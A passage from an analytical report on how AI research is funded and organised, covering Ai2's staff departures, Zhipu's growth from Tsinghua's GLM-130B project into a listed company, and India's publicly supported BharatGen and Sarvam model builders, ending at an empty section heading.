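MolmoWeb 2, which operates a web browser, came out on 2 December. Reinforcement learning on live websites raised its largest version's success rate on one test from 64.8% to 75.3%, according to Mynavi News' *Ai2、ブラウザ操作AI「MolmoWeb 2」公開 有害な依頼を断る判断を学習、拒否率95.5％* (2026). No simple program can check such tasks, so another AI model graded the attempts. Molmo 3, the last of the four, can judge distances and surfaces in three dimensions. ENTER.CO's *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6* (2026) reports that in Ai2's own tests, Molmo 3 beat Google's and OpenAI's models on some of these tasks but not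 others.

None of these is a successor to the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. Most are small, and many are built for a specific task. Google is also giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into an open tool for climate projections, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*. The institute can clearly still do good research, but the next Olmo will be a better test of whether it can train a large general-purpose model without most of the people who built the last one.

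### Pay, compute or the funder

The prospect of more compute did not persuade Farhadi to stay. Hilf said that the two had discussed the move for about six months, so their talks began around September 2025, about a month after the OMAI award. The new cluster was not yet running, but it was already expected. It would be large enough to train another model of Olmo's size but far too small to train a frontier model. An institute with a public cluster can therefore keep researchers who want to do good open science and still lose those who want to build the strongest model in the world.

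Pay is harder to judge because the terms of Microsoft's offers aren't public. Ai2 offers $159,650 for a postdoctoral post, according to its *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*. That is more than the average American computer science professor earns but less than half the total pay of a research scientist at a large technology company, according to Stanford HAI's figures. So a nonprofit can outbid universities for junior staff but can't offer shares that might make someone rich. The gap between Ai2's pay and company pay was probably much wider for senior researchers.

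The reported change at the fund is consistent with who left, since most of them built models. But Microsoft was looking for people who build models, and would presumably have hired much the same group without the change. Some may have left to follow colleagues. Farhadi and Lebrecht had worked together at Xnor.ai, a startup that grew out of Ai2, then at Apple after it bought the startup, and then at Ai2 again.

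Lambert's departure is more useful than the other ten for telling the possible motives apart. He said in his farewell message that Ai2 has plenty of resources, and he didn't take a company job, so he probably didn't leave for chips or a higher salary. This suggests he left because of the institute's direction or the difficulty of starting new projects there. However, he is only one person, and people tend to be polite about their employer in a farewell message.

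The dual appointments protected the University of Washington more than Ai2. When three professors left Ai2 for Microsoft, the university kept them, though it now shares their time with Microsoft. Their secure university posts let them change outside employers at little risk, so the arrangement that had helped Ai2 recruit professors also made it easier for them to leave.

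## From a Tsinghua laboratory to a listed company: GLM and Zhipu

Unlike the Olmo team, which left Ai2 for an existing company, computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded their own, Zhipu, and continued their research at the university. Their GLM language models began as academic work in 2021. Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai, has become one of China's leading AI developers and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

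### The Knowledge Engineering Group

Zhipu's founders met in Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. According to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news site, Tang Jie earned a doctorate there in 2006 and then worked on AMiner, an academic search engine that has served more than 30 million users. Tang founded Zhipu in June 2019 with two colleagues, Zhang Peng (now chief executive) and Liu Debing (now chairman). Pandaily, a site that covers Chinese technology, also names the Tsinghua professor Li Juanzi as a co-founder and reports that the company first worked on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts).

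Zhipu turned to large language models after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. It took part in Wudao 2.0, a project of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), where Tang was a leading figure. The Wudao model, unveiled in 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. It was a mixture of experts, so it used only some of its parameters at a time. According to Caixin Global, training was still so slow and expensive that Zhipu went back to smaller models.

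### Learning by filling in blanks

The smaller models used a training method that Du, Qian and colleagues (2021) introduced in *GLM*. The researchers worked at Tsinghua, BAAI, MIT and a Shanghai institute, and none listed Zhipu as an employer.

GPT-3 learned to predict each token from the ones before it. BERT, the Google model mentioned earlier, learned to fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides, which makes it good at interpreting a passage but poor at writing one. GLM, short for General Language Model, combines the two approaches:

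1. Software picks random stretches of a text, three tokens long on average, until they cover at least 15% of it.
2. It replaces each stretch with a single blank, whatever the stretch's length.
3. The model reads the remaining text in both directions and fills in the blanks in a random order. Within each blank it writes from left to right, and it can see the blanks it has already filled.

The training program tries to make the average of this quantity, over all possible orders, as large as possible:

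Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | text with blanks, stretches already filled in)

Here sᵢ is the i-th stretch that the model fills in, and P is the probability it gives to the correct words. Suppose the text is "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" and the software blanks out "boils" and "degrees Celsius". The model might start with the second blank. If it gives "degrees" a probability of 0.5, "Celsius" 0.8 and stopping there 0.9, the whole stretch has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. It then fills in the first blank with the second already complete.

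Each token has two position numbers, one for the location of its blank in the text and one for its place within the blank. The blank doesn't show how many words are missing, so the model has to learn when to stop. This suits a model that will later answer questions, since the length of an answer isn't known in advance.

Du and colleagues trained GLM models of the same two sizes as BERT, on the same kind of text, and the models scored 4.6 and 5.0 points higher than BERT on a set of language-understanding tests. The larger model had only 340 million parameters. Even so, when the researchers compared GLM with a model trained on more text, they had the resources for only half as many training steps as that model's developers had used.

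### Finding chips for GLM-130B

In December 2021 the Tsinghua group decided to train a Chinese and English model on the scale of GPT-3 and let anyone download it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe the project in *GLM-130B*. At first, no organisation would pay for such a large model and let the team give it away. The first attempt, in January 2022, used a small donation of chips, and the team soon found it had badly underestimated the difficulty. Another Tsinghua group specialising in parallel computing helped fix the software. In March the team was still short of chips, so it adapted its code to run on four kinds, three of them Chinese.

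Zhipu ended the search on 26 April by sponsoring 96 servers, each with eight A100 chips. Caixin Global reports that the company had been buying used GPUs from game developers to save money, but Zeng and colleagues don't say where these servers came from. Training ran from 6 May to 3 July. With 768 chips for 60 days, the team had up to 1.1 million GPU-hours, almost exactly what BLOOM used that year on the same type of chip. BigScience valued its grant at €3 million. At that value, Zhipu's donation was worth about a quarter of the 84 million yuan ($12 million) the company spent on research in 2022.

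Practical limits set both the size of the model and the amount of training. The team wanted the finished model to run on a single server with 320 gigabytes of chip memory. At two bytes per parameter, 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the calculations. The team then trained on as much text as it could in 60 days, 400 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, this took:

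6 × (130 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ calculations

That is about three tokens per parameter, slightly more than BLOOM had but far below the 20 that DeepMind recommended in March. The team knew of DeepMind's result, but following it would have meant a smaller model or a much longer training run.

### More than 30 failed trials

More than 30 trials at this scale failed before the final run. One model broke down after a week because a random setting differed between parts of the cluster, so the training program was comparing the model's predictions with the wrong text.

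The most persistent problem was a sudden jump in the error, after which the model might never recover. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the training program's corrections to the model became unusually large a few steps before each jump, mostly in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. They reduced the corrections to that layer to a tenth of their normal size, which removed most of the jumps. The final run had only three, although broken hardware interrupted it many times.

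On the MMLU knowledge test, GLM-130B scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-3 and 12.7 points higher than BLOOM. It also set a record of 80.2% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. When the team restricted it to reading from left to right, it did only about as well as GPT-3 on this test. The advantage therefore seems to have come from the blank-filling method, which a university group had developed with little compute.

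The team released GLM-130B's weights, code, training logs and an account of what went wrong. It also compressed the weights to half a byte per parameter, or 65 gigabytes in total, with almost no loss of quality. The model could then run on four gaming graphics cards, which many university laboratories could afford. The release did not include the full training data, so the model was not fully open.

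### One professor on both sides

Of the paper's 18 authors, 15 listed only Tsinghua as their affiliation, two listed only Zhipu and one listed both. Tang, who led the project, was among the 15 despite having co-founded Zhipu, its sponsor. Two students directed the daily work under Tang, so GLM-130B counts as academic-led. Zhipu has since told investors that GLM-130B was the company's own first model of that size.

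Three of the students who did much of the work were also interns at Zhipu for part of the project. The company sent staff to help evaluate the model and build a demonstration website. Three Tsinghua research groups also contributed, so the students could draw on more expertise than the young company had.

In April 2025 Tang was still both director of Tsinghua's Foundation Model Research Center and Zhipu's chief scientist, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring*. There seems to be no public record of how Tang or the students divide their time. This matters because Zhipu's employees and some of its consultants agree that the company owns what they develop for it, so whether the company or the university owns a person's idea may depend on which job it came from.

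Tang's position also differs from that of the Washington professors who joined Microsoft. Yicai Global reports that Tang, Liu and their allies together held almost 37% of Zhipu's votes. A professor with a large stake in a company can gain when students choose problems that help it, even if other problems would make better theses. But without Zhipu's chips, the Tsinghua students might not have been able to train GLM-130B.

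### Research spending and losses

Zhipu's spending grew much faster than its sales until 2024. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which the company published under its formal name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology. The 2026 figures come from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

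| Million yuan | Revenue | Research and development | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 84 | 144 |
| 2023 | 125 | 529 | 788 |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,195 | 2,958 |
| 2025 | 724 | 3,180 | 4,718 |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 2,131 | 2,072 |

In 2024 the company spent seven yuan on research for every yuan of revenue. By the first half of 2026 this had fallen to just over two. The 2025 loss overstates the cash Zhipu was losing because it includes a 937 million yuan rise in the book value of investors' shares, which counted as debt because investors could redeem them. The listing ended those redemption rights.

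Z.ai spent 482 million yuan on pay for all its staff in the first half of 2026, less than a quarter of its research budget. Researchers' pay was therefore a small part of that budget, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that compute was the company's largest expense in early 2025.

Z.ai is still much smaller than the leading American companies. It spent about $317 million on research in the first half of 2026. By the estimate given earlier, that was roughly 5% of what Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the same period.

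### State customers, investors and export controls

Much of Zhipu's early revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, which public bodies prefer for privacy. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that telecommunications firms, which are mostly state-owned in China, provided 13.6% of the revenue from these installations in 2025, and other public-sector customers provided 29.4%. The installations made up 85% of total revenue in the first half of that year, so the two groups together accounted for about 36% of all sales.

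This dependence has probably fallen. Installations brought in only 13.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and online access brought in the rest. Some online customers may also be public bodies, but Z.ai reports more than 7 million registered users, and its sales grew mainly because programmers used its models to write code.

Zhipu also received state money through investment. In March 2025 it raised 1 billion yuan from investors that included state-backed funds from Hangzhou, according to DIGITIMES, a technology news site. ChinaTalk also lists the technology companies Tencent and Meituan as shareholders. Zhipu says it raised over 8.36 billion yuan before listing, about half the 16 billion that DIGITIMES reported.

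In April 2025 the company began preparing to list on a mainland Chinese exchange, but it chose Hong Kong instead. ChinaTalk attributes this choice to a wish to attract more foreign investors. The company raised HK$5 billion on 8 January 2026. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI seeks up to 640 million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported that the offer valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion) and that about 70% of the proceeds would fund research on general-purpose models.

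The share price then rose until Zhipu was worth HK$1 trillion in June. Taibo's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026) reports that the company sold another 4% of itself in July for HK$31.4 billion. That is about $4 billion, more than the entire $3.1 billion foundation that supports Ai2. No university or nonprofit institute can raise money by selling shares, but a share price can also fall quickly. Google's market data later put Zhipu's value at about HK$313 billion, less than a third of its peak.

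The United States added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to its Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to sell them certain American technology. Zhipu told investors that, since the start of 2022, it had not relied on any items covered by the rules. GLM-130B was trained on NVIDIA chips in 2022, so this claim presumably depends on which items the rules covered.

The company has since moved much of its work to Chinese hardware. Z.ai reports that more than 100,000 Chinese chips now help run its models for customers. The chips' limited memory made very long texts hard to process, so Z.ai's engineers wrote special software to compensate. The Tsinghua team had got its training code running on Chinese chips in 2022, but only because it couldn't find enough NVIDIA chips.

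### What changed between 2022 and 2026

| | GLM-130B in 2022 | Zhipu in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18 authors | 981 permanent staff in June 2026; a research team of 657 a year earlier |
| Chips | 768 A100s for 60 days | Over 100,000 Chinese chips to serve customers; number used for training not public |
| Parameters | 130 billion, all used for every token | 355 billion in GLM-4.5; 320 billion in GLM-5.3-Flash, with 18 billion used for each token |
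| Training text | 400 billion tokens | About 30 trillion tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Pace | One large model | Six versions in 11 months |
| Published | Weights, code, training logs and failures | Weights and some descriptions of methods |

The staff numbers aren't directly comparable, because the company also employs salespeople and administrators, and the authors had help from others. The company's staff shrank by 10% in the first half of 2026, while its research spending was a third higher than a year earlier.

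The models' rank improved too. GLM-130B was slightly better than GPT-3, which was already two years old. In late June 2026, GLM-5.2 ranked second in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on Code Arena's list for building web pages, according to Caixin Global, though that is only one kind of programming. Z.ai cites a broader measure, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, on which its models rose from 32 with GLM-4.6 in September 2025 to 60 with GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

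Zhipu has also concentrated on fewer products. In 2025 it offered models for text, images, video and speech, but by mid-2026 coding was its main source of revenue. This fits the economic model of Aghion and colleagues, in which companies develop an idea more narrowly than universities do.

Z.ai still lets people download its models' weights, and outside researchers study them, as Apollo Research did with GLM-5.3. The company has commercial reasons for this, and told shareholders that its models get feedback from real tasks through wide distribution. It is more selective about sharing its methods. A company blog describes some of the ways it builds training tasks for GLM-5.3, whereas the 2022 team published its training logs and a month-by-month list of its mistakes. Z.ai also restricts its most sensitive cybersecurity capabilities to researchers it has verified.

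### Did becoming a company cause the gains?

GLM depended on a company even in its academic phase. Zhipu was almost three years old when it supplied the chips for GLM-130B. Compute on that scale could also come from outside industry, since BigScience got the same number of GPU-hours from a French public grant.

The timing of the spending also suggests that being a company was not enough on its own to increase research spending. Zhipu had been a company for three and a half years by the end of 2022, yet it spent only 84 million yuan on research that year. Spending rose sixfold in 2023 and fourfold in 2024, after investors saw from ChatGPT that language models could be a good business. As a company, Zhipu could sell them shares, which Tang's university group could not have done.

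Z.ai compared 27 leading models from five developers and reported that all five had made progress. Academic projects also grew. Training Apertus, released in 2025, took about 22 times as many calculations as training GLM-130B.

The compute for a single pre-training run doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. In a mixture of experts, only the parameters used for each token count towards the rule of thumb. If GLM-5.3-Flash saw its training text once, its pre-training took:

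6 × (18 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ calculations

That is about half of what Apertus took. Z.ai reports that this model outperforms GLM-5.2, which came second on the web-page list. A public supercomputer could have supplied the compute for the same pre-training run, though not necessarily for all the experiments that led to it.

Post-training is a more likely explanation. GLM-5.3 has the same design and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, but the company spent another month training it on long tasks. On Z.ai's own coding test, the share of tasks it completed rose by more than 50%. Comparing the two models is close to a controlled experiment on post-training. It shows what a company gains from having engineers who can build thousands of practice tasks and start on the next version immediately, though not that only a company could have done the work. The Swiss team took ten months to produce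 its first update to Apertus, while Zhipu released six versions in about the same time.

Zhipu is also a selected example, because failed spinouts attract much less attention. Tang's group had helped build a record-sized model before most of the money arrived, so it might have done well in any institution that gave it enough chips. China's other leading open-weight developers are companies too, including DeepSeek, which did not grow out of a university laboratory. This makes it more likely that being a company helps, but those companies also had far more money than any Chinese university group is known to have had. A better test would compare Zhipu with an equally strong laboratory that received similar funding and engineers but stayed inside a university.

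## India's two publicly supported builders: BharatGen and Sarvam

India offers a closer comparison than Zhipu's history does, because the same government programme supports both an academic-led project and a company. The IndiaAI Mission helps pay for computing at BharatGen, a consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, and at Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru. Both train language models from scratch and showed new ones at a government summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

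India's cabinet approved ₹10,372 crore for the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, or about $1.2 billion (a crore is 10 million). Officials chose twelve builders of large models from over 500 proposals, according to the government's Press Information Bureau, and BharatGen is the only university consortium on the list. The Mission has since extended its support to 20 proposals. Five of them had produced a public model by the time of a parliamentary reply summarised in Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*.

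### A nonprofit company and a startup

BharatGen began in September 2024, according to *BharatGen AI To Complete Text Models In 22 Indian Languages This Month* (Kanchwala, 2026). Mint reports that IIT Bombay set it up as a nonprofit that December. It is a Section 8 company, which can't pay profits to its members under Indian law. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, a computer science professor at IIT Bombay, directs it, and eight other academic institutions take part. BharatGen is therefore academic-led, even though a company does the work.

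Ramakrishnan says in The Federal's *India's focus shifting from AI adoption to production* that BharatGen has close to 60 full-time engineers. Few university laboratories have that many people whose careers don't depend on publishing papers. The size of Sarvam's research team doesn't seem to be public.

Sarvam's founders, Pratyush Kumar and Vivek Raghavan, came from AI4Bharat, a laboratory at IIT Madras that develops tools for Indian languages. They started the company in 2023 and announced $41 million from venture investors that December. BharatGen can't raise venture capital because it is a nonprofit.

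The two sides overlap despite their different legal forms. IIT Madras belongs to the BharatGen consortium, and BharatGen trained its first language model partly on AI4Bharat's Sangraha, a collection of Indian-language text.

### What the government promised

Several figures are in circulation for each builder, and some of them describe the same money.

| Figure | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|
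| ₹235 crore | BharatGen's support from the science ministry |
| ₹988.6 crore | BharatGen's IndiaAI award, as announced in September 2025 |
| ₹1,058.82 crore | The same award, in later accounts |
| ₹246.7 crore | The full cost of Sarvam's chips |
| ₹98.68 crore | The government's reported share of that cost |

The ₹235 crore goes through a technology hub at IIT Bombay, according to the Department of Science and Technology's *Dr. Jitendra Singh hails "BharatGen" as India's first sovereign multilingual and multimodal*. The much larger award came from the electronics and IT ministry, which runs the IndiaAI Mission. The ministry's secretary told The Tribune that BharatGen would get ₹988.6 crore over one year to build models of around a trillion parameters.

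Mint gives ₹1,058.82 crore for the award of 18 September 2025, the same month as the announcement, so this figure shouldn't be added to the ₹988.6 crore. The reason for the 7% difference is unclear. IIT Bombay's *The BharatGen Initiative* uses the higher figure and puts total support at ₹1,293 crore. Ramakrishnan's total, "more than Rs 1,235 crore", also fits the higher figure better, because ₹235 crore and ₹988.6 crore add up to only ₹1,224 crore.

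The government selected Sarvam on 26 April 2025, almost five months before BharatGen's award. The essay site veda.ng, which has traced the Mission's spending, cites press reports that Sarvam got 4,096 H100s for six months. The bill was ₹246.71 crore, of which the government would pay ₹98.68 crore, or 40%, the same share that IndiaAI reportedly pays for other users.

The bill also agrees with the programme's prices. Running 4,096 chips for six months gives about 17.9 million GPU-hours, three times what Apertus took to pre-train:

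₹246.71 crore ÷ 17.9 million GPU-hours ≈ ₹138 an hour

The lowest bid to supply the Mission with H100s on a monthly basis was ₹134 (about $1.50) an hour, so ₹246.7 crore is almost certainly the full cost.

*Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution*, a February 2026 note from the government's Press Information Bureau, puts Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore, which suggests a larger subsidy, perhaps a full one. The government may have agreed to pay everything, or the figure may only count the value of the chips. Another Bureau note puts support for startups at up to 25% of compute costs, which matches neither account. Depending on which figures are right, BharatGen's total award is between five and thirteen times as large as Sarvam's.

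BharatGen's money is a grant, while Sarvam's reportedly consists of compulsorily convertible debentures, loans that must later turn into shares and could give the government 1–2% of the company. If ₹98.68 crore bought a stake of that size, Sarvam would be worth between ₹4,900 crore and ₹9,900 crore, or roughly $560 million to $1.1 billion.

### Money granted and money spent

IndiaAI, the body that runs the Mission, had received only ₹400.94 crore for all its work by 9 February 2026, or 3.9% of the approved budget, according to a parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng. Even if all of it had gone to BharatGen, it would have covered only about two-fifths of BharatGen's award, which was almost five months into its one-year term. BharatGen could have used more of the award than that if chip suppliers were still waiting for payment, but it can't have received most of it in cash.

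Press reports said the award would give BharatGen 13,642 NVIDIA chips for a year. At the H100 price above, those would cost about ₹1,600 crore, more than the award, so many of them are probably cheaper models or not available for the full year. The Economic Times later reported, citing an IndiaAI letter, that suppliers had committed 33,099 chips to the Mission, that IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them, and that users were running 7,418. If the letter came after BharatGen's award, BharatGen can't have had all its chips by then.

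*IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost* (Agarwal, 2025) reported that most of BharatGen's award was for compute and less than a quarter for staff. Nobody has published what either builder spent. The Mission's supporters usually cite the number of chips on offer instead. In March 2026, News On AIR, the state broadcaster's news service, reported more than 38,000 chips and 190 approved projects, including 46 with startups and small firms and 27 with researchers or academia.

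### From Param-1 to Sarvam 105B

| Model | Builder | Announced | Total parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Param-1 | BharatGen | 2025 | 2.9 billion | All |
| Sarvam-M | Sarvam | 2025 | 23.6 billion | All |
| Param2 | BharatGen | February 2026 | 17 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Sarvam 30B | Sarvam | February 2026 | 32 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | February 2026 | 106 billion | 10.3 billion |

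Sarvam made Sarvam-M by further training Mistral Small, a French model. BharatGen and Sarvam trained the others from scratch. The three newest are mixture-of-experts models.

BharatGen has published a detailed account of Param-1, which it unveiled before the IndiaAI award. Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues (2025), in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*, describe three phases of pre-training:

1. The model learned from 5 trillion tokens, 3.48 trillion of them English and 1.52 trillion Hindi.
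2. It was still poor at recalling facts, so the team added 2 trillion tokens from sources such as encyclopedias and textbooks, including matched English and Hindi sentences.
3. A last 500 billion tokens included more long documents.

Over the three phases, 37% of the tokens were Hindi. The team removed code and mathematics because it wanted a model for conversation and general questions. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the pre-training took:

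6 × (2.9 × 10⁹) × (7.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ calculations

That is about 91,000 GPU-hours at the chip speed assumed for Apertus. At the Mission's H100 price, it would cost ₹1.2 crore, or half a percent of the science ministry's ₹235 crore in support. The real run was probably less efficient, but even at several times that cost, nearly all of the money would be left for staff, data, experiments, and speech and document models.

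Much of the technical problem is splitting Indian words into tokens. Pundalik and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama splits the average word of Kannada, a language of southern India, into 13.8 tokens, while BharatGen's splits it into 2.2. Each extra token takes computation, so a model with a poor tokenizer is slower and more expensive to use in Kannada than in English. However, the team trained Param-1 with NVIDIA's Nemotron tokenizer rather than BharatGen's.

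Post-training also relied on foreign models. The team used China's DeepSeek-V3 to write practice questions and answers from Indian texts, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models to grade them. About 207,000 more examples came from Ai2's Tülu 3 project. A country that controls its model's weights can therefore still depend on what other developers choose to release.

Less is public about how Sarvam trained its models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) describes the training data only as internally curated. Sarvam used the Mission's chips at Yotta, an Indian data-centre firm whose H100s had also trained Param-1.

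Param2 covers 22 Indian languages, while Param-1 covered only Hindi and English. Agarwal and Jain link Param2 to AIRAWAT, a national computing facility outside the Mission's chip scheme, though they haven't confirmed how BharatGen trained the model. If they are right, the Mission's money may have contributed little to Param2.

### Tests that cover both builders

The most direct comparison is in the Param-1 report, which tests Param-1 against Sarvam-1, an older Sarvam model with 2 billion parameters. The results in the report's text don't match those in its tables. This table gives Param-1's lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where Sarvam-1 did better.

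| Test | Lead in the report's tables | Lead in its text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science, English) | −1.5 | +8.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge, English) | −1.7 | +6.5 |
| MMLU in Hindi | −5.3 | +2.7 |
| MILU (Indian examinations, Hindi) | +1.7 | About +6 |
| MILU (Indian examinations, English) | +4.2 | About +6 |
| SANSKRITI (Indian culture, English) | +7.5 | Ahead, no figure |

Param-1's two scores on the Hindi version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also appear to be wrong. They are identical to its English scores, 71.4% and 73.4%, and no other model in the comparison reached 44% in Hindi.

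Param-1 is ahead on the two India-specific tests in both versions, so that result is more believable than the rest. It still doesn't show much about the builders. Param-1 is 45% larger than Sarvam-1, and its own developers ran the tests. Param-1 scored only 30% on MILU in Hindi, where guessing among four answers would give 25%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B beat both Indian models on all three India-specific comparisons.

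*INDICPARAM* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a newer test that might have settled the matter, has 13,207 multiple-choice questions in 11 less-used languages of the region, such as Maithili, Santali and Bodo, plus a set that mixes Sanskrit and English. The questions come from a national examination for university teachers and doctoral candidates. Annotators corrected the scanned text by hand and labelled each question as testing either language or factual knowledge.

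Google's Gemini 2.5 did best, with 58%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 45% and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 43%. The smallest models scored between about 27% and 31%, again close to guessing. Agarwal and Jain list IndicParam as a test of both Sarvam 30B and Param2, but neither is among the 20 models that Maheshwari and colleagues tested in their paper, which came out before either model.

Researchers at the Indian Institute of Management Indore, a member of the BharatGen consortium, wrote the test and list BharatGen as an affiliation. They had a reasonable excuse to leave out Param-1, which wasn't trained on the languages in the test. But if BharatGen now ran the comparison itself, its link to the test would be a conflict of interest. The questions were also public for years before anyone trained these models, so some may be in the training data. An outside group could run the comparison cheaply,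 since both builders have released their models and a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.4 billion parameters per token needs little computing to answer 13,000 short questions.

Agarwal and Jain's own review, from August 2026, collects published scores and runs no new tests. It shows a large difference in how much the builders report. Sarvam has results in general knowledge, coding, web search and Indian languages. BharatGen's published results are mostly on Indian languages, and the review counts Param2 among models with coding scores without giving one. For the newest models, it is hard to find even one Indian-language test in common:

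| Model | Indian-language tests reported |
|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | IndiVibe, MILU |
| Sarvam 105B | IndiVibe |
| Param2 | SANSKRITI, MMLU in Hindi, HellaSwag in Hindi and three others |

Sarvam reports that its larger model, Sarvam 105B, scores 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, the set of competition problems on which Apertus 1.5 scored 71%. Many strong models now do well on both tests. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure facts on the web, Sarvam 105B scored 49.5%, compared with 77.1% for Inkling, a larger American open-weight model, and 91.2% for China's Kimi K3.

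Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reports independent scores of 18 for Sarvam 105B and 12 for Sarvam 30B on the version of the Intelligence Index in use in April. Both models scored below foreign models of similar size but above the earlier Sarvam-M, which scored 8.

Agarwal and Jain work for the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the national identity system and is a Sarvam partner. Their finding that Sarvam reports more is easy to check, so this connection matters less than it would if they had ranked the models by quality. They warn that a missing score doesn't mean a model is bad. They also found that ten of the twelve builders the Mission first selected had published no results in the areas the study covered. They suggest that the government require publicly funded builders to report results on a minimum set of tests. If the Mission had done that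 from the start, its two best-known builders would now be much easier to compare.

### Licences and users

Sarvam, a startup, released both of its 2026 language models under Apache 2.0, the same licence as Apertus. BharatGen, a nonprofit, lets developers download and adapt its first models, but according to IIT Bombay it planned to start charging companies in 2026 to license models for production use. The consortium owns the core models and may share ownership of versions developed with industry partners.

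Both choices make sense given how the builders are paid. BharatGen's award was for one year, so it needs another source of income to keep its engineers. Sarvam can sell services built on its models, and free weights help advertise them. Neither builder's models are as open as Apertus. BharatGen has explained more about its training data, at least for Param-1, while Sarvam's licence gives users more freedom.

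BharatGen's demonstrations include Krishi Sathi, which answers farmers' spoken questions on WhatsApp, e-VikrAI, which writes product listings from a photograph, and DocBodh, which explains official documents. The science department calls these proofs of concept. BharatGen is also working with Amrita Hospitals on software that turns speech into summaries for medical records. IBM announced a partnership with BharatGen in September 2025. IIT Bombay says BharatGen's applications are more than prototypes, but it doesn't say how many people use them.

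Sarvam appears to be further along than BharatGen. The Press Information Bureau credits Sarvam's conversation service with over 100 million interactions in 11 Indian languages. India's identity authority plans to run Sarvam's software on its own premises for voice services and fraud alerts. Sarvam also has agreements with state governments for a 50-megawatt AI data centre in Odisha and a 20-megawatt one in Tamil Nadu, where IIT Madras is a partner. Much of this is still planned, and the note that describes it reads like an advertisement. The interaction count also doesn't measure how many people use the two large models, since the service could run on others.

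### Plans for a trillion parameters

Both builders want to train a trillion-parameter model. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*, a think-tank review, describes Param2 as a step towards BharatGen's trillion-parameter "mother model". Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that Sarvam plans to train its model from scratch in India and charge a fifth of what foreign rivals charge.

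BharatGen's one-year award was due to end around September 2026. In June, BharatGen showed its language, speech and vision models at an event in France, according to Free Press Journal's *IIT Bombay Takes Homegrown AI BharatGen To The World Stage*. In August, Agarwal and Jain's list of what the Mission's builders had produced still included only one BharatGen model, Param2, which has less than 2% of the parameters originally targeted.

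The size sounds more expensive than it is. Suppose that a trillion-parameter mixture of experts used 30 billion parameters for each token and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Its pre-training would take:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations

That is about 1.9 million GPU-hours, or ₹25 crore at the Mission's price. Such a run loses more time moving data between chips than the earlier estimate allows, so the true cost might be two or three times as high. Even then, it would be well under Sarvam's six-month allotment and a small part of BharatGen's award. The harder parts are likely to be running the experiments beforehand, getting enough good text in Indian languages, and doing the post-training that separated K2 Think V2 from Apertus.

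### Why the match is imperfect

Sarvam is about a year older than BharatGen and joined the Mission earlier. When Sarvam presented its new models in February 2026, ten months had passed since its selection and five since BharatGen's award. That is a big difference because training and testing a model can take most of a year.

Comparing the largest models would also be unfair, since Sarvam 105B uses more than four times as many parameters per token as Param2. Sarvam 30B is a better match because it uses the same number per token as Param2, although it has nearly twice as many in total.

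BharatGen and Sarvam also have different goals. BharatGen's aims include training people and building a shared base for Indian companies, and it deliberately left code and mathematics out of Param-1. Sarvam needs customers, many of whom want software that can write code or use other programs. A coding test would favour Sarvam for reasons that have little to do with which project is better run.

The public figures are also misleading because they leave out private capital. BharatGen's public support is several times larger than Sarvam's, but Sarvam had already raised $41 million privately, more than the full $28 million cost of its government-arranged chips. With that money, it could hire engineers and build data pipelines before the Mission chose it.

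Sarvam has so far produced larger models and published more test results than BharatGen, with less public money. This is only slight evidence in the company's favour, because BharatGen had received at most a fraction of its main award when it released Param2, and may have trained the model on other machines. BharatGen's first large model trained with the full award would be much better evidence of what an academic consortium can do with a company-sized budget.

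## How OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek pay for research

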